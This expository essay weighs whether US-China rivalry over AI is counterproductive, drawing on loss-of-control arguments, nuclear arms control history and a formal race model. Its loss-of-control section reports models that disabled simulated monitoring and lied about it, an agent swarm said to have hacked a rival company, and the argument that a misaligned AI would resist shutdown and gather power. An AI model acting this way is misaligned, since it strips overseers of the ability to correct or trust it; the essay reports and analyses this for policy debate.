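# Whether great-power rivalry over AI is counterproductive when advanced AI threatens every state

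## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Great-power rivalry over artificial intelligence (AI) is competition between the strongest states, mainly the United States and China, for a lead in AI and the power that lead may bring. Some researchers, diplomats and former officials hold that this rivalry is counterproductive because the most advanced AI could harm every country, whichever one builds it, and rushing to win makes that harm more likely, including for the state that rushes. Greminger (2026), in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, bases the case for cooperation on a shared instinct for self-preservation. Greminger, who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, was responding to President Donald Trump's remark in July 2026: "Whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period."

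The dispute concerns two levels of AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans, so one system could do the work of both an accountant and a lawyer. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A good chess program already has that kind of advantage over a club player, but only at chess. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that many people now expect AGI within a decade and a few think it is already here. They add that superintelligence might follow soon after if AI systems take over the work of improving AI.

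### Four premises and the people who deny them

Set out as an argument, the claim has four premises:

1. Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe that falls on all states.
2. Rivalry makes that catastrophe more likely.
3. What a state gains by winning does not outweigh the added risk.
4. Restraint, or coordination between the rivals, is achievable.

An opponent needs to break only one of these, and different opponents go for different ones.

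Some people doubt that advanced AI threatens every state with catastrophe. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, notes that part of the field regards AI as a "normal" technology whose full adoption will take decades. If that is right, the rivalry is ordinary industrial competition, and there is no shared disaster for it to bring closer. The political scientist James Fearon has asked how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that is assumed to be something nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real risk. That is a fair answer, though it shows only that the danger is possible.

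Others accept the danger but deny that rivalry makes it worse. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the United States in 2024 to compete fiercely, partly because a state with a comfortable lead can slow down at the critical moment and use the time to work on safety. Advocates of racing also argue that safety researchers learn most from the most capable models, so slower progress in AI also means slower progress in making it safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reconstruct this argument in *Against racing to AGI* but reject the case for racing. Rendall and colleagues likewise argue that a race cuts the time for safety research, draws money and people away from it, encourages secrecy and lets the least cautious builder set the pace. Aschenbrenner's plan works only if the leading state does slow down, and a government that fears being overtaken has an obvious reason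 not to.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 specialists rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They put "competitive dynamics", which is not limited to competition between states, among the five most severe sources of harm for the next five years. They also judged that five risks would still carry a more than 10% chance of catastrophe after pragmatic countermeasures, but competitive dynamics was not one of them. The study's threshold for catastrophe was fairly low, since a loss of $100 billion would meet it.

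A third group accepts that advanced AI is dangerous and that rivalry adds to the danger, but would race anyway because it thinks defeat would be just as bad. During the Cold War, people who reasoned this way said "better dead than Red". Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang that officials who think like this might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

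The remaining opponents would like restraint but do not think it would work. Sullivan, who supports talks with China, explains why their doubts are reasonable. Inspectors can detect the signatures of missiles and warheads, but counting algorithms and working out everything a given algorithm can do is much harder. The same model may also have both scientific and military uses. Rendall and colleagues also concede, against their own position, that better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run.

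Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list four assumptions that advocates of racing have to make: AGI is feasible soon; whoever controls it while competitors do not will gain a decisive advantage; a nation's security depends on who holds that advantage; and somebody else is racing or soon will be. A decisive advantage is a lead in power so large that no rival or coalition could resist its holder. For much of their argument, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant all four assumptions and still conclude against racing. The two camps can therefore agree about how powerful AI will become, because their disagreement is about what happens to the winner.

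### Why experts think people could lose control of AI

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. Suppose a householder gives an agent the keys and the bank passwords. The agent starts paying the wrong people, and by the time the householder notices, it has changed the locks and passwords.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review to which over 100 experts contributed, lists three conditions for such an outcome. The system must be able to undermine control, for instance by hiding its behaviour from monitors, carrying out long plans and surviving attempts to shut it down. It must also tend to use that ability. Finally, people must have deployed it where it has the opportunity to do so, such as in a power grid or a cloud computing service.

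A model can develop this tendency even though hardly anyone sets out to build a disobedient machine, because developers do not write its goals line by line. They reward behaviour during training, and this can go wrong. The reward may be a poor measure of what they want. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, feedback made models better at convincing human evaluators that an answer was correct, but no better at finding correct answers. The model may also learn the wrong lesson from its examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place.

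Rendall and colleagues argue that a highly capable AI system with a slightly wrong goal would have a reason to gather power and resources and to resist being switched off, because power, resources and continued operation are useful for almost any goal. The system would not need to be malicious or conscious. They borrow Stephen Hawking's comparison to an engineer who has nothing against ants but floods an anthill to build a hydroelectric dam.

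Researchers have seen some of this behavior, mostly in laboratories. Bengio and colleagues report that models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated monitoring and then made false statements about what they had done. In February 2026 they judged that the systems of that time could not yet combine such abilities over long periods in the real world, although the length of tasks agents could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019. That judgment quickly became outdated. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) mentions a swarm of 700 agents inside OpenAI that hacked into a rival company during the summer to solve a problem.

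The most careful audit of the experiments is *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026). They checked whether each of 19 studies of eight worrying properties measured what it was designed to measure, covered the whole property, and would hold outside the laboratory. Their overall verdict is "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the quality of the evidence, not a probability. Support was broadest for strategic deception. Two studies of autonomous replication, meaning a system's ability to copy itself to new machines, had conflicting results, and the evidence on situational awareness was, on balance, against the property. The models dated from mid-2025 or earlier. Uuk and colleagues add that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous properties under realistic conditions, so thin evidence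 is a poor basis for concluding either that AI systems have these properties or that they don't.

In December 2024 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely it was that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the results, which came out in September 2026. Only about a tenth of the researchers invited replied, and the sample probably underweights staff at the leading AI companies. The L.A. Times reports that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, one of those companies, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%. Some government officials are also worried. *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance*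 (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a survey in which nearly half the respondents had worked for the Defense Department or still did.

None of these numbers is based on past cases, because there are none. Bengio and colleagues trace the disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. Sceptics think that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Definitions of loss of control also differ. Uuk and colleagues use the term when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system, while *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses it only when there is no clear path to regaining control. The Singapore document also allows for slower and less dramatic routes, in which AI systems accumulate economic,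 cultural and governmental influence. Rivalry could speed this up even if no AI system rebels, because a state that keeps humans in every decision may fall behind one that does not.

### Who bears which danger

Loss of control is only one of the dangers in this debate, and a great deal depends on who would suffer from each.

Losing control of an advanced AI would harm everyone, including the state that built it. Katzke and Futerman (2024) use this point to argue against racing in *The Manhattan Trap*. The case for racing assumes that a superintelligence could overpower the armies of great powers. If so, a superintelligence that escaped control could also overpower the army of the state that built it.

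Attacks by non-state groups are also a shared danger. Sullivan's examples include terrorists who use AI to paralyse infrastructure or design new bioweapons, and who might attack either country. Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, argues that most AI risk is unlike nuclear weapons, which belong to a handful of states, are kept in known places and are controlled through chains of command.

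War between the powers would hurt both of them and many bystanders, but the powers would also be its cause. Military AI may leave states less time to make decisions in a crisis. A state that believes its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage may also attack first, perhaps by striking the rival's data centres.

Domination by a rival is different, because a disaster for one side is a victory for the other. But Katzke and Futerman argue that the few people in control of a superintelligence would have the same overwhelming power over their fellow citizens as over foreigners, so the winning state's public might lose too.

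| Danger | Who bears it | Does a lead protect the state that holds it? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Every state | Only if the leader spends the lead on safety |
| Attacks by non-state groups | Every state | Partly, through better defences, but capable models spread |
| War between the powers | Both powers and bystanders | Doubtful, since a lead may provoke an attack |
| Domination by a rival | The loser | Yes |

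The last column shows why people who agree on most of the facts can reach very different conclusions. Those who fear domination above all see a lead in AI as protection, while those who mainly fear loss of control see it as time that a careful government might use well but a frightened one will waste.

Scholars of international relations distinguish between absolute gains, which improve a state's own position whatever happens to others, and relative gains, which improve its position compared with a rival's. Suppose a new bus stop brings one shop ten extra customers a day and the shop across the road twenty. The first shop has gained absolutely but lost relatively, and its owner may sensibly oppose the bus stop if the competitor can use the extra income to drive the shop out of business. The fear of domination is a fear about relative gains. A catastrophe that ruins both shops is an absolute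 loss, and it hardly matters which of them was ahead.

Katzke and Futerman accept the political scientist Nathan Sears's argument that a threat to the existence of humankind is, by extension, a threat to the survival of every nation, but they deny that this settles what a state will do. In their example, American leaders are about to build superintelligence and see a 10% chance of losing control of it. If they hold back, they see a 20% chance that China will build it, with either loss of control or Chinese domination as the result. Leaders who consider those two outcomes equally bad will build it, because building carries the lower risk.

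The answer depends on how much weight each outcome is given. If Chinese engineers would also lose control one time in ten, holding back carries a 2% chance of lost control and an 18% chance of domination. It is then the better choice whenever domination is less than about 44% as bad as a catastrophe for all humanity. The example also keeps China's 20% fixed whatever the United States does. That is a large assumption, because a visible American programme might well change China's decision.

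### Which game the rivals are playing

The interaction between the two sides' choices is called the security dilemma. Steps that one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe, and they respond in kind. For example, a man who is afraid of burglars buys a guard dog, and his neighbour, who is afraid of the dog, buys a bigger one. Rendall and colleagues see the same risk in AI. They argue that China does not obviously behave as if it were racing to superintelligence, but that it may feel compelled to start if it comes to believe that a race is on.

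Whether the two sides can stop racing depends on how each ranks the possible outcomes. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer joint restraint to joint defection. For example, two shopkeepers would both rather close on Sundays than both open, but each makes more money by opening whether or not the other does, so both open. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show that advocates of racing see AI this way. In the advocates' ranking, the best outcome for a side is to race alone, followed by joint restraint, then a race by both, and the worst is to hold back alone.

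Katzke and Futerman argue that the rivalry is instead a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, in which each side prefers restraint if it expects the other to show restraint, and otherwise prefers to race. In their account, racing while the other holds back is no longer a state's best outcome, because the winner risks war, losing control of its AI and wrecking its own political system.

The two games call for different remedies. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by cheating even if it fully trusts the other to comply, so an agreement needs penalties heavy enough to make cheating the worse option. In a trust dilemma, good evidence of the other side's restraint is enough. That evidence may be unavailable, and if each side expects the other to race, both will rationally race. Which game the states are in depends on who bears the dangers. The advocates of racing rank the outcomes correctly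 if the winner can safely enjoy its dominance, while Katzke and Futerman do if the winner shares in the catastrophe.

### Three conclusions of rising strength

People who call the rivalry counterproductive disagree about what to do about it. The mildest conclusion is that the rivals should cooperate on safety while they go on competing. Sullivan, who worked to keep the American lead in AI as US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, holds this position. He thinks it would be deeply irresponsible for the two countries to race ahead without discussing the risks. This conclusion needs only weak versions of the four premises. A modest chance of a shared disaster and some hope that talks will achieve something are enough, and even a committed believer in American primacy can accept it.

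A stronger conclusion is that governments should put safety before competition and give up speed when the two conflict. Rendall and colleagues want the United States to give priority to safety, both alone and with others, and to avoid provoking a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum hold that racing to AGI is in nobody's self-interest. For this conclusion to hold, rivalry must add substantially to the risk of catastrophe, and the prize must be worth less than that added risk. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems, though favouring a slowdown does not settle what to do if China carries on.

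The strongest conclusion is that neither side should try to be the first to build superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman come close to it, since they think both governments would prefer not to build superintelligence if each could verify that the other wasn't building it either. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further and proposes a treaty, on the ground that halting the race would require all the relevant companies and governments to coordinate. This conclusion depends mostly on the premise about feasibility, because if one capable builder evaded the ban, the states that complied could face both domination and loss of control.

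## 1945 to 1991: shared nuclear danger and superpower rivalry

### The plans for international control

Scientists made the common-threat argument about the atomic bomb before anyone had tested one. In July 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr predicted a postwar arms race in a memorandum for President Franklin D. Roosevelt. He wanted the United States to tell the Soviet Union about its bomb project and open talks on joint control of atomic energy. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) points out that Bohr did not explain how such control would work. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, warned that other countries could catch up within four years.

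In June 1945 seven scientists on the project made the case more fully in the Metallurgical Laboratory's *Report of the Committee on Political and Social Problems* (1945), known as the Franck Report after the committee's chairman, James Franck. The report predicted that the bomb could not remain a secret American weapon for more than a few years, because scientists elsewhere already knew the physics, and that without effective international control, a nuclear arms race was certain to begin once the United States revealed that it had the weapon. According to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, the committee wanted a demonstration of the bomb before any use on a city. Vaynman (2005) quotes the report's closing plea to treat the bomb as a question of "long-range national policy rather than military expediency". Ten days after the report, the committee advising President Harry Truman confirmed its view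 that there was no alternative to using the bomb.

Both predictions came true. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, and the two countries' stockpiles grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959. Everyone would have been better off with joint control, but that didn't mean any government could safely go first, and the diplomats of 1946 got stuck on this problem.

The most detailed plan came from a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer leading its technical consultants. They did not believe that inspections alone would work, because if every state ran its own uranium mines and reactors, inspectors would have to catch each diversion of material to a bomb. So the consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, that would own all the raw material, run the mines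 and refineries, and carry out every activity with a military use. States could still run power plants, on fuel that the authority had "denatured" so that nobody could make a bomb from it. The authority would also spread its own plants among countries, so that if the scheme collapsed and governments seized the plants on their soil, no state would start far ahead. Denaturing later turned out to be impossible, so some activities that the plan treated as safe were in fact dangerous.

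Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American position. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission that it had to choose between "the quick and the dead". Williams (2005) calls the speech revolutionary in its aims. Baruch had also changed the plan he was given. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Acheson and Lilienthal had relied on transparency and cooperation more than on immediate punishment. Baruch wanted swift punishment, possibly by atomic attack, and no great-power veto on atomic matters. His version also returned much of the mining and refining to private industry. On 19 June the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a very different plan.

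| | Baruch Plan (United States) | Gromyko Plan (Soviet Union) |
|---|---|---|
| First step | A survey of raw materials, including Soviet ones | A treaty banning atomic weapons |
| End of the American bombs | At the last stage | Within three months of the treaty's start |
| Control | An international authority manages dangerous plants and inspects or licenses the others | A committee under the Security Council |
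| Punishment | International penalties that no state can veto | Penalties under each country's own laws, with the Security Council veto intact |

Each government wanted the other's main concession first. The United States would disarm once it could see what the Soviet Union had, while the Soviet Union wanted the American bombs destroyed before it opened anything important to foreigners. In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, follows the talks until their suspension in November 1949, shortly after the first Soviet nuclear test. The United Nations dissolved the commission in 1952.

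### Why control failed

Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, considered the Soviet position and observed that Moscow had only two bargaining advantages: the Americans knew neither how far its research had progressed nor how much uranium it had. Baruch was asking Moscow to disclose both, after which Washington would decide whether to continue negotiating. If the Americans then withdrew, they would still have their bombs and would also know a good deal about the Soviet programme.

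A fairer timetable would have helped, but Zaidi and Dafoe identify a deeper obstacle. Inspections thorough enough to assure the Americans that there was no secret bomb plant would also have revealed targets for American bombers. Soviet leaders had reason to fear this. In the late 1940s, American planners struggled to choose targets in the Soviet Union because they knew so little about it. Several prominent generals favoured using force before the Soviet Union got the bomb, and even Bertrand Russell, the philosopher and sometime pacifist, wanted the United States to threaten war.

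Baruch spent much of his effort on the veto, which mattered far less. If a great power broke the treaty, the only serious sanction would be war, which the other states could wage regardless of the Security Council's rules. Wu also faults the American negotiators for relying too heavily on a technical plan and paying too little attention to what the Soviet Union needed.

The people in charge were also much less frightened than the scientists. Stalin fully committed to building a Soviet bomb after August 1945 and does not seem to have feared either the weapon or an arms race. Many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years, and one war plan assumed that it would probably last until 1956. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime Manhattan Project to build the bomb, compared American industry to an automobile and Soviet industry to an oxcart. A government that expects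 to stay well ahead has little reason to make concessions to end the race.

By mid-1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda, so the December vote is weak evidence of how a sincere offer would have fared. Zaidi and Dafoe think the failure had enough causes that removing any one of them would not have prevented it. They can imagine success only in a very different world, such as one where Stalin died in 1945 and left more accommodating successors, the two countries had fewer conflicts in Europe and Asia, or their military strength was equal. They also suggest that leaders might have been far more worried about the arms race itself, which would have changed only their beliefs and left the rivalry in place. They admit that their account of Soviet motives rests on much less historical research than their account of American ones.

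### Does rivalry cause the failures?

The political scientist Nathan Sears looked for a general pattern behind such failures. He studied macrosecuritisation, the process by which states come to treat a danger as a threat to humanity that justifies exceptional joint action. Whether this happens depends on more than the size of the danger. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay that draws on Sears, gives the example of a coal plant near a border whose smoke kills ten people a year in the neighbouring country. Nobody would expect the neighbour to bomb the plant, but many would expect it to bomb the same place if a missile fired from there killed five people.

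Sears counts a case as a failure only if somebody with a reasonable claim to be heard called the danger a threat to humanity's existence and proposed extraordinary action, and states then did too little to remove or reduce it. His study therefore excludes dangers that nobody raised in those terms. Of the ten attempts that *Against Aschenbrenner* lists from his work, states acted at least partly on four: the spread of nuclear weapons, biological weapons, nuclear winter and the ozone hole. They failed on the other six: international control of atomic energy, global warming, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, artificial intelligence, the "climate emergency" and the loss of biodiversity.

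In his dissertation abstract, reproduced on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, Sears argues that efforts against a common threat succeed or fail mainly because of consensus or rivalry among the great powers. Leaders may see the danger as one to humanity or to their own nation, and if they focus on the nation, they fear their rival more than the common threat. He names three influences on which view prevails: how stable the distribution of power is, which domestic groups influence the government, and what leaders themselves believe. All three worked against control of nuclear weapons in 1946. The United States had the bomb and the Soviet Union was trying to get it, the American military opposed giving it up, and neither Truman nor Stalin was convinced that it threatened humanity.

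The ten cases are weaker evidence than ten separate cases would be, because four concern nuclear weapons and two concern the climate, so they are hardly independent. AI is also one of the ten, but that case is still in progress and can't be used to predict what states will do about AI. The scoring is also open to dispute. In *Nathan Sears*, a tribute to a colleague, Belfield (2023) doubts that the Biological Weapons Convention should count as a success, since the Soviet Union cheated, and suggests limits on missile defences as a success that Sears missed. Making both changes would replace one success with another and leave the total at four.

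The timing of the four partial successes is a bigger problem for the thesis, because all four began during the Cold War. In 1968, the superpowers agreed on the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons while the Soviet Union was arming North Vietnam against American troops. But efforts on climate and biodiversity made poor progress in the 1990s, when the United States had no serious rival. Whether states act jointly therefore depends on more than whether they are rivals.

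Sears could answer that joint action depends on whether the great powers agree about the particular danger, not on whether they are hostile in general. But that would not explain very much, because powers that agree to treat something as an emergency are already close to acting together. The three influences are more useful because a researcher could in principle measure them before knowing the result.

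The history of 1946 is better evidence than the tally, because the participants left a record of their reasons. American opponents of control wanted the bomb to deter a Soviet attack, and Soviet leaders rejected inspectors partly because they feared an American attack. Rivalry was plainly a cause in that case, though not the only one. Nothing comparable happened with biodiversity. Rivalry seems to do the most harm when the dangerous thing is also a source of power over the rival. The gases that damaged the ozone layer, by contrast, were useful in refrigerators, but no country could use them to dominate another.

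Matthew Rendall, who co-wrote the paper on the "triple risk" of an AI race, gives rivalry a smaller part. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (Rendall 2026, *European Journal of International Relations*) examines how dangerous technologies become permanent. His summary, *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, begins with the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, people cannot agree on how dangerous it is. By the time they agree, armies, alliances and budgets have been built around it, and removing it has become expensive. Rabitz reaches a similar conclusion in a theory of technology regulation in which uncertainty blocks strong agreements early on and lock-in limits them later.

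Rendall (2022), in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, also calls nuclear deterrence a "front-loaded good", because the living enjoy most of the benefit while later generations bear much of the expected harm. Deterrence may make major wars less frequent, he says, but it makes war far worse when it fails. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of failure is 1% a year. The chance of at least one failure would then be about 4% over a president's four-year term, but about 95% over 300 years. The chance of getting from the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949 to the end of the Soviet Union in 1991 without a nuclear war would be roughly two in three, so we can learn little from the Cold War's peaceful outcome about whether relying on deterrence was wise.

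This can happen without ordinary people being selfish. Rendall cites surveys in which many Americans and Russians thought nuclear war had a sizeable chance of killing them, yet most did not name it among their country's biggest problems. It seemed far off, and they could do nothing about it. He also allows that deterrence might be a good gamble for the generation that makes it. This complicates the common-threat argument, because generations may not share a danger equally even when all states face it.

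The end of the Cold War supports Rendall. If rivalry alone had kept the weapons in place, the Soviet collapse should have made them dispensable. Washington and Moscow did cut their arsenals deeply, but each kept thousands of warheads. Other scholars explain this inertia differently. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, thinks that nuclear states' need for a stable identity makes them reluctant to disarm. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, look at how people think about time, because calling a threat existential means saying that humanity's time may run out.

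Rivalry still mattered, because a state needs deterrence only if it has an adversary to deter. The most plausible reading is that rivalry did much to get nuclear weapons built, and that lock-in then kept them after the original reason had weakened. If so, the early years of a new technology are unusually important, and they are also when people know least about the danger.

### What the superpowers agreed on, and where one cheated

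The smallpox campaign shows how far the superpowers could cooperate when neither had to give up anything it needed in their rivalry. Viktor Zhdanov, a Soviet deputy health minister, proposed worldwide eradication in 1958. The Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, and an American, Donald Henderson, ran the World Health Organization's intensified campaign from 1967. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

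Other agreements dealt with nuclear weapons directly. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between the American and Soviet leaders took hours to arrive, so in 1963 the two governments set up a direct teleprinter link, the "hotline". In the early 1960s the United States also shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, locks that prevent the unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) argue in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that this was possible because each side benefited from preventing accidental detonation of the other's weapons, and because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

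The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was more ambitious and more self-serving. The superpowers shared an interest in restricting other countries, which was much easier than restricting themselves. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections, while the five that already had them promised only to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Two of those five, France and China, did not join until 1992. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy had feared a world with 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s, but there were still fewer than ten in 1991.

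The superpowers eventually accepted limits on their weapons in the 1972 agreements known as SALT I. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, contrasts these agreements with the Baruch Plan, which it says failed because countries were reluctant to give up sovereignty. That explains part of the difference, but circumstances had also changed. By 1972 both sides had large arsenals, so neither had to disarm first. Satellites also let each side count the other's missile silos without sending inspectors, which greatly eased the conflict between transparency and security. The two sides went further in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, when American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this helped progress on arms control.

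Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) concludes from this history that partial, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than a monopoly over a dangerous technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957 with far weaker powers than Baruch had wanted, is an example of such enforcement and has outlived the Cold War. But partial measures left the superpowers free to build tens of thousands of warheads, so anyone who recommends the same approach for AI should say how much racing they would accept.

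The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is the strongest warning against trusting states merely because they have signed a treaty. It banned a whole class of weapons but gave nobody the right to inspect. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, which Belfield describes as the largest ever and the only one whose capacity came close to that of nuclear weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and the Russian government admitted the truth only in 1992. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the programme, later said that it had produced smallpox as a weapon, even though the Soviet Union had done much to eradicate the disease.

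People who distrust arms control reasonably cite the Soviet violation of the biological weapons treaty. The treaty did not prevent the violation, and other governments did not prove it for two decades. Yet the Soviet Union did not win by cheating, partly because the United States could still deter it with nuclear weapons. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, before there was a treaty, and could risk being wrong about Soviet compliance. A country that stopped work on a technology that could bring a decisive advantage would not have similar protection if a rival cheated.

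The superpowers mostly did not trust each other, but the agreements that lasted usually let each side keep the forces on which its survival seemed to depend. Under these agreements, the two sides also shared information that did not make an attack easier. Where the agreements limited important weapons, each side could detect major violations without relying on the other's word. Fear also helped, at least when it was recent and both sides felt it. For example, they set up the hotline within a year of the Cuban crisis.

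### How AI differs from the bomb

AI meets those conditions less easily. In 1946 nuclear energy had almost no civilian role, so an international authority could have taken over the industry at little economic cost. Zaidi and Dafoe note that AI is already a major economic technology used worldwide. An authority that owned every potentially dangerous AI system would control a good part of the modern economy. It would also have to separate civilian from military systems, and the planners of 1946 could not draw that line reliably even for uranium.

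Ownership also differs, because governments funded and controlled the early nuclear programmes, whereas private companies do most AI development. A government can regulate its companies, but an agreement between two heads of state now binds people who did not negotiate it and may have strong commercial reasons to resist it.

AI is harder to contain than nuclear weapons because it can be copied. Each bomb needs its own fissile material, which somebody has to mine and process, whereas a trained AI model is a file that a thief can copy. Katzke and Futerman note that even the Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union. The Soviet secret police also printed 30,000 copies of a translation of the official American account of the bomb. The Soviets still had to build reactors, but someone who steals a finished model needs only enough computers to run it. The satellites that made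 the agreements of 1972 possible also have no obvious equivalent for software, so researchers now propose to check computer chips and data centres.

In theory, a state can also tell when it has enough nuclear weapons. Once it can survive an attack and destroy the attacker in return, more warheads add little. Zaidi and Dafoe see no such plateau in the strategic value of AI, and without one it is hard to say what level of capability two rivals could both accept as enough.

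The remaining difference supports the common-threat argument. A nuclear weapon is dangerous mainly because a person may decide to use it, though accidents are possible, and deterrence works by giving that person a reason not to. Loss of control of AI, which Rendall and colleagues single out as the one danger that past arms races did not have, can happen without an enemy or a decision to attack, so threats of retaliation would not prevent it. A state also gets no safer from this danger by building its own AI, whereas Stalin could reason that a Soviet bomb would make the Soviet Union safer.

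That only helps if leaders believe in the danger. Hiroshima had shown what the bomb could do, and efforts to control it still failed. In 2021, Zaidi and Dafoe thought the accident risks of AI were harder to grasp than the bomb's dangers and more likely to sound fantastic. Rendall expects the temptation to come in small steps. He borrows an image from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known advocates of halting the development of superintelligence, in which AI companies are climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money, except the top one, which explodes and kills everyone. Nobody knows which rung is the last, so climbing one more always looks like a reasonable risk.

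## From 2013: models of a race that trades safety for speed

The ladder in the dark explains why a company might climb too far even without a competitor. If it has one, stopping also means losing the money to that competitor. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) worked out how much safety the competitors in such a race would give up. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University released the paper as a technical report, and the journal *AI & Society* published the article version in 2016.

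The model can show which features of a race would cause rivalry to make a catastrophe more likely, and some of them are surprising. But it contains no data, so it cannot prove that rivalry between the United States and China has this effect.

### How the 2013 model works

Imagine several restaurants racing to open first on a new street. Each can save time by skipping checks on its gas pipes, but an explosion would destroy the whole street. In the model, n teams compete in the same way to build the first powerful AI:

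1. Chance gives each team a capability, which is equally likely to be any number between 0 and μ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. Each team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI.
4. The AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.

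A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works. Here e is "enmity", the loss a team feels when another team wins. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as the disaster. Enmity therefore measures how bad domination is compared with a catastrophe for all, the same ratio that determined whether the American leaders in Katzke and Futerman's example should build superintelligence.

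The number μ sets how much ability matters compared with skimping on safety. Safety can change a team's score by at most 1. If μ is 10, an able team can usually take every precaution and still win. If μ is close to 0, all the teams are about equally able and the least careful one wins.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose every team chooses the same safety level s, and one team considers lowering its level by a tiny amount ε.

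- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ.
- Each extra win replaces a rival's win, worth s(1 − e) to the team, with its own win, worth s. The difference is se, so the team gains ε × se/μ.
- In the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster. It loses ε/n.

The team stops cutting corners when the gain equals the loss, so se/μ = 1/n, or s = μ/(ne). If the formula gives more than 1, the team chooses complete safety. The risk of disaster is 1 − s.

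With μ = 1, two teams and an enmity of 1, the risk is 50%. It falls to about 17% at an enmity of 0.6, and to zero at 0.5 or below. With five teams and an enmity of 1, it is 80%.

In the race with a 50% risk, each team's expected payoff is 0.25, because it has an even chance of winning and its AI then has an even chance of working. If both teams chose complete safety, each could expect 0.5. But a team that chose complete safety alone would win only one race in eight, for an expected payoff of 0.125. Racing is therefore counterproductive for both teams, even though it is the better choice for each as long as the other races.

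### What the teams know about each other

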